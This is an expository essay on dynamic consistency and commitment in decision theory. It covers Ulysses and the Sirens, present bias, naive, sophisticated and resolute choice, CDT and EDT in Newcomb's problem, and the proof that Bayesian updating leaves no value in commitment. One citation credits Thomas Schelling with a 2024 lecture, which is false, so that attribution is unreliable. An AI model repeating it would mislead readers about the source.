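# Dynamic consistency of decision procedures, and why an agent might want to bind its future choices

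## Decision procedures, plans and commitments

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose. A decision procedure is a rule that takes the agent's beliefs, aims and options and returns a choice. An agent that faces a series of choices can apply its procedure to each one as it comes, or it can make a commitment, which is a step taken now that fixes or removes a later choice. An agent that wants to commit expects its procedure to choose badly later, at least by its current standard. Economists have been studying since the 1950s why an agent would want to commit, and philosophers and game theorists have asked whether this desire counts against the procedure.

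The usual illustration comes from Book 12 of the *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and still get home, so he tells his men to lash him to the mast and, if he begs them to set him free, to bind him "more tightly still" (translation from the Perseus Digital Library).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the story as a tree with two choice points. At the first, Ulysses can have his men tie him up and reach Ithaca with some humiliation, or he can sail unrestrained. If he sails unrestrained, he later hears the song and must choose between staying on the island for good and sailing on with his dignity intact. Before setting out, he likes sailing on with his dignity intact best and staying on the island least, but he knows that the song will change his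 mind. A naive agent ignores that knowledge, heads for the outcome it now likes best, and ends up on the island. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later prefer, rules out the branches it will not follow, and takes the best of the rest, which for Ulysses means being tied to the mast. A resolute agent keeps to its earlier plan although it would now prefer otherwise. The entry expresses doubt about resolute choice because choosing against one's own preferences seems to defy the notion of a preference. It also reports the complaint that Ulysses, though wise in his first choice, does worse over the whole voyage than a man who could simply have listened and sailed on.

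### Two reasons for binding oneself

Wanting to be tied to the mast seems strange at first, because it means wanting to give up options. Elster, in *Ulysses Revisited*, starts from the ordinary case, in which people would rather have more money and more occupations to choose from, and have no motive for throwing options away. The philosopher Verbeek (2007) reports in *Rational Self-Commitment* that, on Elster's definition, an agent commits itself when it acts now so that its later options are only some of those it would otherwise have had.

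Ordinary planning doesn't give an agent a reason to bind its future choices either. In one of the Tanner Lectures (2024), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of deciding in summer whether to reserve a ski holiday eight months away. People normally want their winter preferences to settle the matter, so in summer they try to guess what those will be. A commitment is useful only when the earlier self's preferences conflict with the later self's.

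A change in what an agent wants can give it a reason to bind its future choices. Verbeek recasts Ulysses as an office worker who means to go home to dinner and must pass a bar called the Sirens. If he will still want to go home when his friends call out to him, he has nothing to guard against. If he is weak-willed, he will go in against his own better judgement. But if his preferences change at the door, then going in is rational at that moment, according to the orthodox theory of rational choice. In that case the earlier and later Ulysses both reason correctly, and they disagree because they want different things. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Pelc (2026) raises this problem with his graduate students by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

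In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) showed how such a change can occur without an outside temptation like the Sirens. He imagined a person dividing a fixed stock of consumption over time, who discounts the enjoyment of each future date according to how far off it is. Strotz set risk aside and assumed that the person's expectations about future desires and means all come true. Even so, the person will generally abandon the plan that is best today, because the weights shift as each date comes nearer and a different plan becomes best.

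The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and decision theory, gives the example of someone who values $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks. One formula that fits this preference divides each sum by the number of weeks to wait. When the $100 is 52 weeks away and the $200 is 53, the values are about 1.9 and 3.8, so the person would much rather wait for the $200. When the $100 is three days away and the $200 is ten, the values are about 233 and 140, so the person now prefers the $100. Someone who foresees this reversal has a reason to lock in the larger sum in advance, or to "precommit", the word Strotz used.

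Strotz also identified the one kind of discounting that never produces this conflict. The weight on a date *t* units away must be *k*ᵗ, so that each further unit of delay reduces value by the same proportion. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the person keeps to the old plan. The psychiatrist Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self-Control*, describes this rule as keeping valuation consistent over time "in the absence of new information".

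The other reason for an agent to bind itself is that its information may change even while its wants stay the same. Shefrin (2025) distinguishes two kinds of behaviour that economists call dynamically inconsistent: people repeatedly put off until tomorrow what they could do today, and people plan which risks they will accept in different contingencies, then change their minds as events unfold. Discounting the future at a steady rate prevents the procrastination but not the changes to contingency plans.

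It is more puzzling that an agent whose wants are stable might bind its future choices. A Ulysses who foresees that his wants will change has an obvious motive for overruling his later self, who will pursue different ends. An agent with stable wants will have a later self that pursues the same ends and knows more, so that later self seems ideally placed to decide. If the agent would still rather bind its later self, then either the extra information or the way the decision procedure uses it must be doing some harm, and it is not obvious how either could.

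### One observation, two acts

Suppose a farmer with a ripe crop can harvest today for a guaranteed $60,000, or wait a week and get $100,000 if the weather stays dry and nothing if a storm comes. She cares only about the money and values each additional dollar equally. Before choosing, she reads a barometer, which shows either "low" or "high". The reading is her observation, and harvesting and waiting are her acts. Her decision tree branches first on the reading, then on the act, then on the weather.

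Her prior consists of the probabilities she holds before she looks:

| | Storm | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer low | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Barometer high | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

When she reads the barometer she updates, which means that she replaces her prior by probabilities conditional on what she has observed. The conditional probability of a state *s* given an observation *o* is

P(s | o) = P(s and o) / P(o).

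After a low reading the probability of a storm is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. After a high reading it is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. After a low reading, waiting has an expected utility of 0.25 × $100,000 = $25,000, so she does better to harvest for $60,000. After a high reading, waiting has an expected utility of about $83,300, so she does better to wait. These judgements are called interim because she makes them after the observation but before she knows the outcome.

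She could also have decided ex ante, before looking at the barometer. She would then be choosing between policies, each of which specifies what to do after every possible observation. There are four, and she can use the prior to calculate the expected utility of each. Under the third policy in the table below, for instance, she harvests and collects $60,000 with probability 0.4, which contributes $24,000. With probability 0.5 she waits and the weather stays dry, which contributes another $50,000, for a total of $74,000.

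| If low | If high | Expected utility ex ante |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Harvest | $60,000 |
| Wait | Wait | $60,000 |
| Harvest | Wait | $74,000 |
| Wait | Harvest | $46,000 |

The best policy ex ante consists of the same acts she would pick at the interim stage. She would pay nothing to have a neighbour carry out instructions she gave now, before the reading, with no chance to change her mind. A promise to do the same thing whatever the barometer showed would cost her $14,000. Her value of commitment, the most she would pay by her ex ante standard to fix her later choices, is zero. A procedure that gives this result in every problem of a given class is dynamically consistent for that class.

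### Two ways to weigh an act

The farmer's problem is easy in one respect, because whether she harvests has no bearing on the weather. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires states to be independent of acts in any decision problem set up in those terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows what goes wrong when they are not. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and also if he is going to fail it, so he should not study. He has overlooked that studying makes passing more probable.

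To handle such cases one needs the probability of a state *if* the agent performs a given act, and decision theorists disagree about what that "if" means. In evidential decision theory (EDT) it is the ordinary conditional probability. The agent treats its own act as one more piece of evidence and chooses the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on its doing it. With *a* for the act, *o* for what the agent has observed and *u* for utility:

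EDT: EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a, o) × u(a, s).

The trouble, for critics of EDT, is that evidence and influence can come apart. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no effect on the second. In causal decision theory (CDT) only influence counts, and the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The theory has several formulations. In the philosopher David Lewis's, the agent divides its uncertainty into dependency hypotheses, each a full account of how the things it cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. Writing *k* for such a hypothesis:

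CDT: EU(a) = Σₖ P(k | o) × u(a, k).

The act no longer appears inside the probability. The agent can't control which hypothesis is true, so the weights are the same for every act it considers. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) use causal models to express the same contrast in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. An agent following EDT conditions on the act, while one following CDT treats the act as an outside intervention. The intervention cuts the act's links to whatever produced it, so the act gives no evidence about its own causes.

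The two formulas give identical numbers in the farmer's case but different numbers in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. The agent knows all this.

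| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

MacDermott and colleagues assume that the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent that follows EDT therefore treats taking one box as strong evidence that the million is there. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one. If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of chooser, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough for EDT to favor one box.

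An agent that follows CDT reasons that its choice cannot change whether the million was put in the box. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, taking only the one box has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value $1,000 higher. Since this is true for every value of *p*, the agent takes both.

Those who favour one box point out that people who take one box end up rich. Defenders of CDT answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that anyone facing the boxes is right to take both. Some also concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that a rational person should prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, even though the act itself is irrational. A follower of CDT would gladly bind itself to leave the $1,000 behind if it could do so before the predictor made its forecast. After the forecast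 it still wants money, and it need not have learned anything surprising, but its act can no longer influence what was predicted.

Both formulas contain the observation *o* because followers of CDT and EDT first update on what they have seen and then choose the best act. A follower of updateless decision theory (UDT), which the LessWrong wiki credits to Wei Dai, instead finds the policy that is best according to the prior and follows it whatever they observe. In the farmer's case, the best policy and the best interim acts coincide, so she has no use for a commitment under any of the three procedures. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT does have a use for a commitment if they can make it early enough. Which procedures leave their users with no reason to commit, and in which situations?

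## What it means never to want a commitment

To say what it means never to want a commitment, we need a test for whether an agent wants one. Economists and philosophers usually call an agent that never does "dynamically consistent", but they use the phrase for at least four different properties, and an agent can have some of them without the others. For example, a person who has never broken a plan may still pay to restrict her future choices.

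### A hundred dollars or a hundred and fifty

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is available now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) traces reversals like the earlier one between $100 and $200 to this bias.

Suppose a person gives half weight to anything that comes later than today, however much later it comes. On day 10 she can take $100 or wait and receive $150 on day 11. She is certain of all the facts and will learn nothing new in the meantime.

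| | $100 on day 10 | $150 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged on day 0 | 50 | 75 |
| Judged on day 10 | 100 | 75 |

Her choice depends on how she handles the reversal. If she is naive, she plans on day 0 to wait for the $150 but takes the $100 on day 10. If she is sophisticated, she foresees on day 0 that she will take the $100. She can't sincerely plan to wait, so she plans to take the $100 and later does. If she is resolute, she decides on day 0 to wait and does so on day 10, although she would have taken the $100 if she had first faced the choice that day.

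The naive and the sophisticated chooser both end up with $100. Foresight changes the outcome only if the chooser can act on it on day 0. Suppose that, on that day only, a bank offers each chooser a contract under which she gives up the later choice and receives $120 on day 11. Judged on day 0, the contract is worth 60. The naive chooser declines because she expects to get the $150, which is worth 75 on day 0, but she ends up with the $100, which is worth 50. The sophisticated chooser foresees this and signs, because 60 is better than 50. The resolute chooser declines and collects the $150.

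The sophisticated chooser has accepted $120 when she could have had $150 by doing nothing. The philosopher Edward McClennen emphasized such cases in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, which gave the first full theory of resolute choice. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (2012), the online edition of one of its chapters, describes an entrepreneur who charges a sophisticated agent a modest fee for a service. The agent accepts, though it would do better, whatever happened, by performing the service itself.

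Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* retells a harsher example from Peter Hammond, which has the same structure as the story of Ulysses. A man would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but he is certain that once he starts he will prefer to go on. Resolute choice can demand a lot, since here it requires the man to stop after he is already addicted.

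### Four properties with one name

McClennen defined dynamic consistency as the absence of any "disparity between the plan originally adopted and subsequent choice" (quoted from his book by Lotito). An agent with this property carries out the plans it forms, so "plan consistency" is a clearer name for it. The naive chooser lacks this property. The sophisticated chooser has it because she forms only plans she will carry out, and the resolute chooser has it because she carries out the plan she likes best.

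To check whether an agent is plan consistent, one has to know which plan it actually had, because any series of choices fits some plan. The economist Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, calls a path of actions considered on its own "vacuously consistent". Lotito finds a sense of "consistent" in Hammond's 1982 papers that is weak for the same reason, since an agent is consistent in that sense however it moves through the decision tree.

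Hayashi himself uses "dynamic consistency" for agreement between an agent's earlier and later preferences. His test treats the agent at each date as a separate self and asks each self which plan it would pick if its choice were final. In the example, the day 0 self picks $150 and the day 10 self picks $100, so they disagree. The questions have to be hypothetical, because if the day 0 choice really were final, there would be nothing left to decide on day 10. The computer scientist Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, similarly calls an agent dynamically consistent if, at every later point, continuing with its original best strategy still seems optimal to it.

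Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers all fail Hayashi's test because they have the same biased preferences. They differ only in how they cope with the disagreement between their present and later selves. Hayashi distinguishes these ways of coping from consistency itself and calls them "resolution", a term that in his usage has no special connection with resolute choice. Sophisticated planning is one of them, and he observes that it requires no unity between the selves, since the later self could be a different person whom the present self knows very well.

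An agent who never breaks a plan can still have a value of commitment above zero. The sophisticated chooser never breaks a plan, but on day 0 she expects an outcome worth $50, and she would get one worth $75 if she could bind herself to wait. She would therefore pay up to $25 that day to do so. The resolute chooser would pay nothing, because she is going to wait anyway.

The remaining property is self-endorsement. An agent endorses its own decision procedure if it would keep that procedure when allowed to choose, on day 0, which one to follow from then on. The sophisticated chooser would not keep hers, because resolute choice would bring her 75 instead of 50. The resolute chooser would keep hers. The naive chooser would too, but only because she wrongly believes it will get her the $150.

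| | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out her plans | No | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier and later preferences agree | No | No | No |
| Value of commitment on day 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| What she would pay on day 0 | Nothing | Up to $25 | Nothing |
| Would keep her own procedure | Yes, by mistake | No | Yes |

A person who discounts at a constant rate has all four properties in this problem. Her preference never reverses, so she plans to take what she will later want and has no use for the bank.

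In 1955, Strotz distinguished between keeping one's plans and having no use for commitments. He supposed that most people are born with a bias towards the near future and that parents and society train them out of it. In some people, the training changes their tastes, so they discount at a constant rate and never want to commit themselves. Others only learn to behave consistently, while their tastes stay the same. They still prefer to bind themselves whenever they can do so under certainty, and they occasionally lapse into what Strotz called "splurges, binges, and extravagances".

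Self-endorsement and a zero value of commitment are harder to tell apart, because a procedure usually matters to an agent only through what it leads the agent to do. If so, and if the agent can choose any policy and any procedure, it will want to change its procedure exactly when it would pay to fix its policy. An agent can have one property without the other when something besides its actions depends on its procedure. Suppose a donor gave $200 to everyone who used sophisticated choice, whatever they chose and whether or not they bound themselves. The sophisticated chooser would now keep her procedure, but she would still pay $25 to bind herself. The two properties can also differ when the agent has a limited range of procedures. If her only alternative were naive choice, she would gain nothing by switching. Philosophers have studied self-endorsement formally under the name "self-recommendation",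 and tiling theorems concern the related case of an agent that could modify its later self.

### How much a commitment is worth

The value of commitment compares two policies by the standard that the agent holds at some moment *t*:

Vₜ = max EUₜ(π) − EUₜ(π_D), where the maximum is over all π in C.

EUₜ(π) is the expected utility of the policy π, judged at *t*. C is the set of policies the agent could fix at *t*, including the option of leaving things as they are. π_D is the policy the agent will follow if it makes no commitment and leaves its later choices to its decision procedure. In the example, V₀ = 75 − 50 = 25, which is also a price in dollars because a dollar paid on day 0 counts in full. For the farmer with the barometer, both terms are $74,000, so the difference is zero.

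The formula also gives 25 for the naive chooser, but she would pay nothing for a commitment. The formula measures how much a commitment would benefit her, judged by her day 0 preferences. That benefit depends on what she will actually do on day 10, while the price she would offer depends on what she expects to do. The two numbers are equal only for an agent that forecasts its own behaviour correctly. Strotz called a person who doesn't foresee the conflict a spendthrift, and such a person may badly need a commitment without ever looking for one.

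Those who do see it coming often pay in ways that are easy to overlook. Strotz mentioned insurance policies and Christmas clubs, savings schemes whose low returns made them hard to justify as investments. He also admitted that he had his own salary spread over twelve months when he could have had it in nine, paying for the commitment with interest he could have used.

#### The date of the offer

Both terms in the formula use the earlier self's valuations. With the later self's valuations, the sophisticated chooser would score 100 − 100 = 0, as would anyone else who does what seems best at the time. The result therefore depends on the date at which the options are valued. In the example, the value of commitment is 25 from day 0 to day 9 and zero on day 10. If the chooser has already bound herself by day 10, she would pay up to $25 to get out, because the remaining $75 is worth as much to her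 that day as waiting.

It isn't obvious that the earlier self deserves this privilege. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the yearly income from an estate. One brother dies each year, the eldest first, and each head of the family has his own favourites. The current head can tie up the estate in an irrevocable trust or spend heavily on his favourites while he has the power. Strotz doubted that anyone could say whose wishes ought to count. In practice, he suggested trusting people's judgement about how to divide their resources among future dates, provided that none of those dates was near.

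In Newcomb's problem, the value of commitment for a follower of CDT depends on when the agent can commit, even though the agent's tastes never change. With the 99% accurate predictor, commitment is worth $979,000 before the forecast, the difference between the expected payoffs of $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. After the forecast, its value is zero.

The crucial date can also differ between procedures. Counterfactual Mugging, a thought experiment from LessWrong, illustrates this. A predictor tosses a coin. On one result it asks the agent for money. On the other it pays the agent a larger sum, but only if a simulation shows that the agent would have handed the money over. A CDT agent will commit to paying if it can do so before the predictor copies it for the simulation. After that it refuses to commit, even if nobody has seen the coin, because its decision can no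 longer affect the copy. An EDT agent will commit at any time until it sees the coin, provided that it takes its own decision as evidence about the simulation. Either agent could reason differently if it suspected that it might itself be the simulation.

#### The commitments on offer

If the only commitment available is the bank's contract for $120, it is worth 60 − 50 = 10 to the sophisticated chooser, so she would pay at most $10 for it. Strotz also considered people who set up penalties for their future selves. Suppose she arranges on day 0 to forfeit $40 if she takes the $100. On day 10 she then compares 60 with 75 and waits, so she never pays the penalty and gains the full 25. But a weak commitment can be worse than none. If the penalty were $20, she would compare 80 with 75 on day 10, take the money and pay the penalty. By her day 0 standard she would end with 40, less than the 50 she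 would have had without any penalty.

Rigid commitments also lose value when the future is uncertain. Strotz thought this explained why people don't bind themselves more often, since risk makes them willing to pay to keep their options open. Suppose there is a one in three chance that the person who owes her the $150 will go bankrupt, and that she will find out on the morning of day 10. A commitment to wait no matter what is then worth 2/3 × 75 = 50 on day 0. She can expect 50 without committing, so she would pay nothing for it. A commitment to wait unless she hears of a bankruptcy is worth 2/3 × 75 + 1/3 × 50, or about 66.7, so she would pay up to $16.67 for it.

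Commitment may therefore have zero value to an agent simply because no useful commitment is available. To test the decision procedure, one has to suppose that the agent could fix any policy free of charge, including one that responds to what it later learns.

### An agent that is both consistent and inconsistent

The sophisticated chooser is dynamically consistent by McClennen's definition but inconsistent by LessWrong's, which counts an agent as inconsistent if, in at least some cases, it strictly prefers to commit early to a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. People using different definitions can easily argue even when they agree about the facts. One person may say, correctly, that CDT and EDT are unstable because their followers want to commit in advance to a choice they won't make otherwise. Another may answer, also correctly, that a sophisticated follower of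 either theory foresees what it will do, plans for it and never departs from the plan.

Replacing "is inconsistent" with "wants to commit" leaves some ambiguity. A sophisticated agent that cannot bind itself knows that a resolution to wait would be futile, so in one sense it doesn't want to make one, but in another it clearly wishes it could bind itself. We can make the question more precise by asking whether the agent would keep its procedure if it could exchange it for any other, which is self-endorsement again. We can also compare the procedure with its resolute version, which picks the best policy at the outset and sticks to it. An agent doesn't need commitments if the two always lead to the same choices. In the example they don't, since the procedure leads her to take the $100 and the resolute version would have her wait.

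Comparing an agent with a resolute one is a good way to define stability, but it is a weak criticism of sophisticated choice. If "stable" means "acts as a resolute agent would", then calling sophisticated choice unstable only says that it isn't resolute. Someone who thinks sophisticated agents are irrational needs a separate argument.

The sophisticated and resolute choosers violate different conditions that McClennen placed on rational choice. One condition, as Lotito explains, requires an agent to value a plan the same way whether it must carry the plan out step by step or can settle it with a single choice at the start. The sophisticated chooser violates this condition because she would pick the $150 with a single choice on day 0 but rules it out when she has to choose step by step. She would pay $25 for a commitment because it would let her settle the plan with a single choice. Another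 condition, which McClennen called separability, requires an agent to choose at each point as it would if it faced the remaining choices with no history behind them. The resolute chooser violates separability, though the sophisticated chooser does not. The naive chooser satisfies both conditions but breaks her plans. With preferences like these, no agent can satisfy both conditions and also carry out its plans.

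### Different readings of "resolute"

In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, McClennen wrote that in his earlier book he had wanted to make room for rational agents' capacity to coordinate with their future selves and to be guided by plans they had deliberately adopted. Readers have interpreted this in several ways, with different implications for the value of commitment.

On the strictest reading, the later self carries out whatever the earlier self decided. Lotito presents resolute choice this way, using McClennen's phrase that the agent treats its first evaluation as "dispositive of evaluation in the future". The agent follows the policy that was best on day 0, so its value of commitment on day 0 is zero by construction.

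Jaffray reads resolute choice as any arrangement by which an agent's successive selves cooperate, so obedience to the first self is only a special case. He cites a passage in which McClennen wrote of a "cooperative arrangement" between an agent's present and future selves. On this reading, the later self needs something to gain from cooperating. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* attributes to McClennen the similar view that the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolve when resolute choice gives the best outcome for the selves together.

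If the bank offers no contract, resolute waiting raises the outcome from 50 to 75 for the self of day 0 but lowers it from 100 to 75 for the self of day 10, who has no evident reason to agree. If the self of day 0 would otherwise sign the contract, which is worth 60 to each self, both would do better by waiting for the full $150, which is worth 75 to each. Their interests still don't coincide completely, because once day 10 arrives with no contract signed, the later self can take the $100. The earlier self therefore has to be able to rely on the later one to wait.

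On this reading, a resolute agent may still want a commitment. Suppose the two selves compromise on an outcome between their favourites, such as $10 on day 10 and $130 on day 11. By the standard of day 0, that is worth 70, which is 5 less than waiting for the $150, so the earlier self would pay up to $5 to bind the later one to wait. Such a difference is ruled out only if the later self fully obeys the earlier one.

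Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys two further ways of defending resoluteness. The first is to argue that it can be rational for an agent not to reconsider. Such an agent makes up its mind on day 0 and doesn't reopen the question on day 10. The second is to assess ways of deliberating before assessing acts, and to argue that it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it calls for an act the agent disprefers.

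Whether a resolute chooser binds herself also depends on what resoluteness is. If it is an ability to commit oneself inwardly, she does bind herself on day 0, and she turns the bank away because she can do this at no cost. If it is a way of weighing options in light of an earlier plan, she does not bind herself. She decides afresh on day 10, with the $100 in front of her, and counts the plan as a reason to wait.

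## When learning gives no reason to commit

An agent whose wants don't change seems to have no reason to overrule a later self that wants the same things and knows more. This is correct in a large class of problems, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Each line uses an assumption, and an agent may have a reason to commit when one of them fails.

### Splitting the sum

Suppose an investor can put money into a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good project earns her $100, a bad one loses her $100, and declining earns her nothing. She cares only about the money and values each dollar equally. Before deciding, she reads a free report that is right 80% of the time, whether the project is good or bad.

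| | Good project | Bad project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable report | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Unfavourable report | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

After a favourable report, the probability that the project is good is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Investing is then worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = $60, so she invests. After an unfavourable report, investing is worth −$60, so she declines.

Before she reads the report, the policy of investing only if it is favourable has an expected value of 0.5 × $60 + 0.5 × $0 = $30. Always investing and never investing each have an expected value of $0, and investing only if the report is unfavourable has an expected value of −$30. The best policy is what she would choose anyway after reading the report, so she would pay nothing to fix her choice in advance.

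The same policy is worth $30 to her before the report and $60 after a favourable one, because the $30 allows for the chance that the report will be unfavourable and she will earn nothing. A favourable report removes that chance and so raises her estimate, but she hasn't changed her mind about which act she should take if the report is favourable.

To see why this happens in general, write the ex ante expected utility of a policy π as a sum over every combination of an observation *o* and a state *s*, where π(o) is the act that the policy prescribes after *o*:

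EU(π) = Σₒ Σₛ P(s and o) × u(π(o), s).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(s and o) equals P(o) × P(s | o). Substituting this gives

EU(π) = Σₒ P(o) × EU(π(o) | o), where EU(a | o) = Σₛ P(s | o) × u(a, s).

There is now one term for each observation, and the only part of the policy that appears in it is the act taken after that observation. If the investor changes what she does after a favourable report, the term for the unfavourable report stays the same. She can therefore make the whole sum as large as possible by making each term as large as possible on its own:

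max over π of Σₒ P(o) × EU(π(o) | o) = Σₒ P(o) × maxₐ EU(a | o).

The left side is the value an agent can expect if it chooses a whole policy from the prior, and the right side is the value it can expect if it waits, updates and then picks the best act. The two are equal, so the value of commitment is zero. The factor P(o) doesn't affect which act is best after *o*, because it multiplies the value of every act by the same positive number.

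If an observation has prior probability zero, its term is zero whatever the agent would do, so the proof doesn't restrict what the agent does after that observation. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, allow for this by requiring the ex ante and interim choices to agree only "almost surely" (with probability one).

When an agent makes several choices in succession, we can apply the same argument to the last choice, treat its value as a payoff of the choice before it, and work back to the first. Siniscalchi (2011) notes that if the agent updates by Bayes' rule and its attitudes to risk don't change, its earlier and later judgements of the best course of action agree.

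### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the agent has the same utility function *u* before and after the observation. Present bias violates this assumption, as in the earlier choice between $100 and $150.

The proof also depends on the agent maximising expected utility. The value of a policy is then a probability-weighted sum over possibilities, which can be split into one part for each observation. Other rules may not allow this. An agent that is averse to ambiguity, for example, may hold several priors and judge each policy by the prior under which it does worst. Lim and Park report that such rules are not generally dynamically consistent, whereas maximising expected utility from a single prior is consistent in any decision problem of the kind they study. They describe a regulator with a published rule for approving drugs who sees the trial data and then rejects a drug that meets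 every condition.

For commitment to have zero value in every problem of this kind, the agent must also update by conditional probability. Suppose the investor trusts reports too little, and after a favourable one thinks the project is good with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. She still invests, so in the original problem she has no use for a commitment. But suppose that after a favourable report she is offered a ticket that costs $70 and pays $100 if the project is good. She now values the ticket at $60 and refuses it. Before the report, she would have valued a plan to buy the ticket after a favourable report at 0.5 × ($80 − $70) = $5, so she would have paid up to $5 to bind herself to that plan. We can construct a ticket like this whenever an agent's new probability differs from the conditional one, provided the observation had some chance of occurring.

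Small or rare departures from Bayes' rule may do little harm. Weinstein (2012) considers a decision maker who occasionally breaks the rule by abandoning a model that has failed a test and adopting a new one. In his setting, dynamic consistency is equivalent to the absence of Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. A decision maker who almost always follows Bayes' rule is exposed only to small Dutch books. An agent may also know that it updates badly. *An Axiomatic Model of Non-Bayesian Updating* (Epstein 2005) models such an agent, which foresees its own updating and allows for it when it plans.

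One assumption is that the agent remembers what it observed, since otherwise it can't choose a separate act for each observation. Another is that it can combine any act after one observation with any act after another. Suppose the investor's contract with her partners requires her to treat all reports alike. She can then only invest always or never, and each policy is worth nothing on average. She would like to invest after a favourable report and decline after an unfavourable one, but the contract forbids that policy. Lim and Park state the second assumption as a rule that one can "paste" two permitted policies together.

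Finally, the proof assumes that the later self follows the procedure. An investor who expects to panic and ignore her own calculations has a reason to bind herself even if the procedure is faultless.

### Branch separability

Branch separability is the assumption that will matter most. It requires that what the agent does after one observation does not change the payoffs after any other observation or the probability of any observation. We can see what each condition contributes by altering the investor's problem.

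The first half fails if the investor has a backer who knows her well and dislikes people who act on favourable reports. If the report is unfavourable, he gives her $80, provided he is sure that she would have declined after a favourable one. Before the report, never investing is now worth 0.5 × $80 = $40, while investing only after a favourable report is still worth $30. Once she has a favourable report, the backer will pay her nothing either way, so investing is worth $60 and declining nothing. She will therefore invest, though she would have paid up to $10 beforehand to stop herself. In counterfactual mugging, the payment after one result of the coin toss likewise depends on what the agent would do after the other.

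For the second half, suppose there is no backer, but the investor can sell a favourable report to someone else for $50 instead of acting on it. An analyst decides whether to release such a report to her. He would release it with probability 0.5 if he expected her to sell it, but only 0.3 if he expected her to invest, and he forecasts her choice correctly. If she gets no report, she earns nothing. A project with a favourable report is still good with probability 0.8, so once she has the report, investing is worth an expected $60, which is more than the $50 she would get by selling. Before the analyst decides, however, a policy of selling is worth 0.5 × $50 = $25, while a policy of investing is worth 0.3 × $60 = $18. She would therefore pay up to $7 to bind herself to sell, because the analyst is more likely to give her a report if he expects her to sell it.

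In general, the probability of an observation and the expected utility after it might each depend on the whole policy:

EU(π) = Σₒ P(o; π) × EU(o; π).

Branch separability means that P(o; π) is the same for every policy and that EU(o; π) depends only on π(o). These two conditions give the sum the form that the proof requires. If either condition fails, choosing the best act after one observation may reduce the value of the whole policy.

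Even when an agent can make only one observation, so that its act cannot interfere with another branch, CDT can give it a reason to commit. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT would pay to commit before the forecast but not after it, because CDT assigns the same act different expected utilities at the two dates. The proof therefore also requires that an act after *o* have the same expected utility, given *o*, whether the agent evaluates it in advance or at the time. EDT meets this requirement in Newcomb's problem, since taking one box is equally good evidence about the forecast at both dates.

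### Why free information doesn't hurt

The same algebra proves a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. If information is free, the expected utility of getting it before choosing is never lower than that of choosing without it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies earlier versions in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and in a note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, published in a journal in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

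An agent that chooses without looking must take the same act whatever it would have observed. The best it can expect is

EU(choose now) = maxₐ Σₒ P(o) × EU(a | o).

An agent that looks first can fit its act to the observation:

EU(look first) = Σₒ P(o) × maxₐ EU(a | o).

After any observation *o*, the best act is at least as good as any single act *a* chosen in advance. This remains true when we average over observations, so looking first is at least as good as choosing now. It is strictly better unless some single act is best after every observation that has a chance of occurring.

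Without the report, the investor's expected gain is zero whether or not she invests. With it, her expected gain is $30, so she would pay up to $30 to read it. Now suppose the initial probability that the project is good is 0.9. She would invest without a report, with an expected gain of $80. An unfavourable report would lower the probability to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and she would still invest. The report is worth nothing to her because it can't change her decision, but reading it does her no harm.

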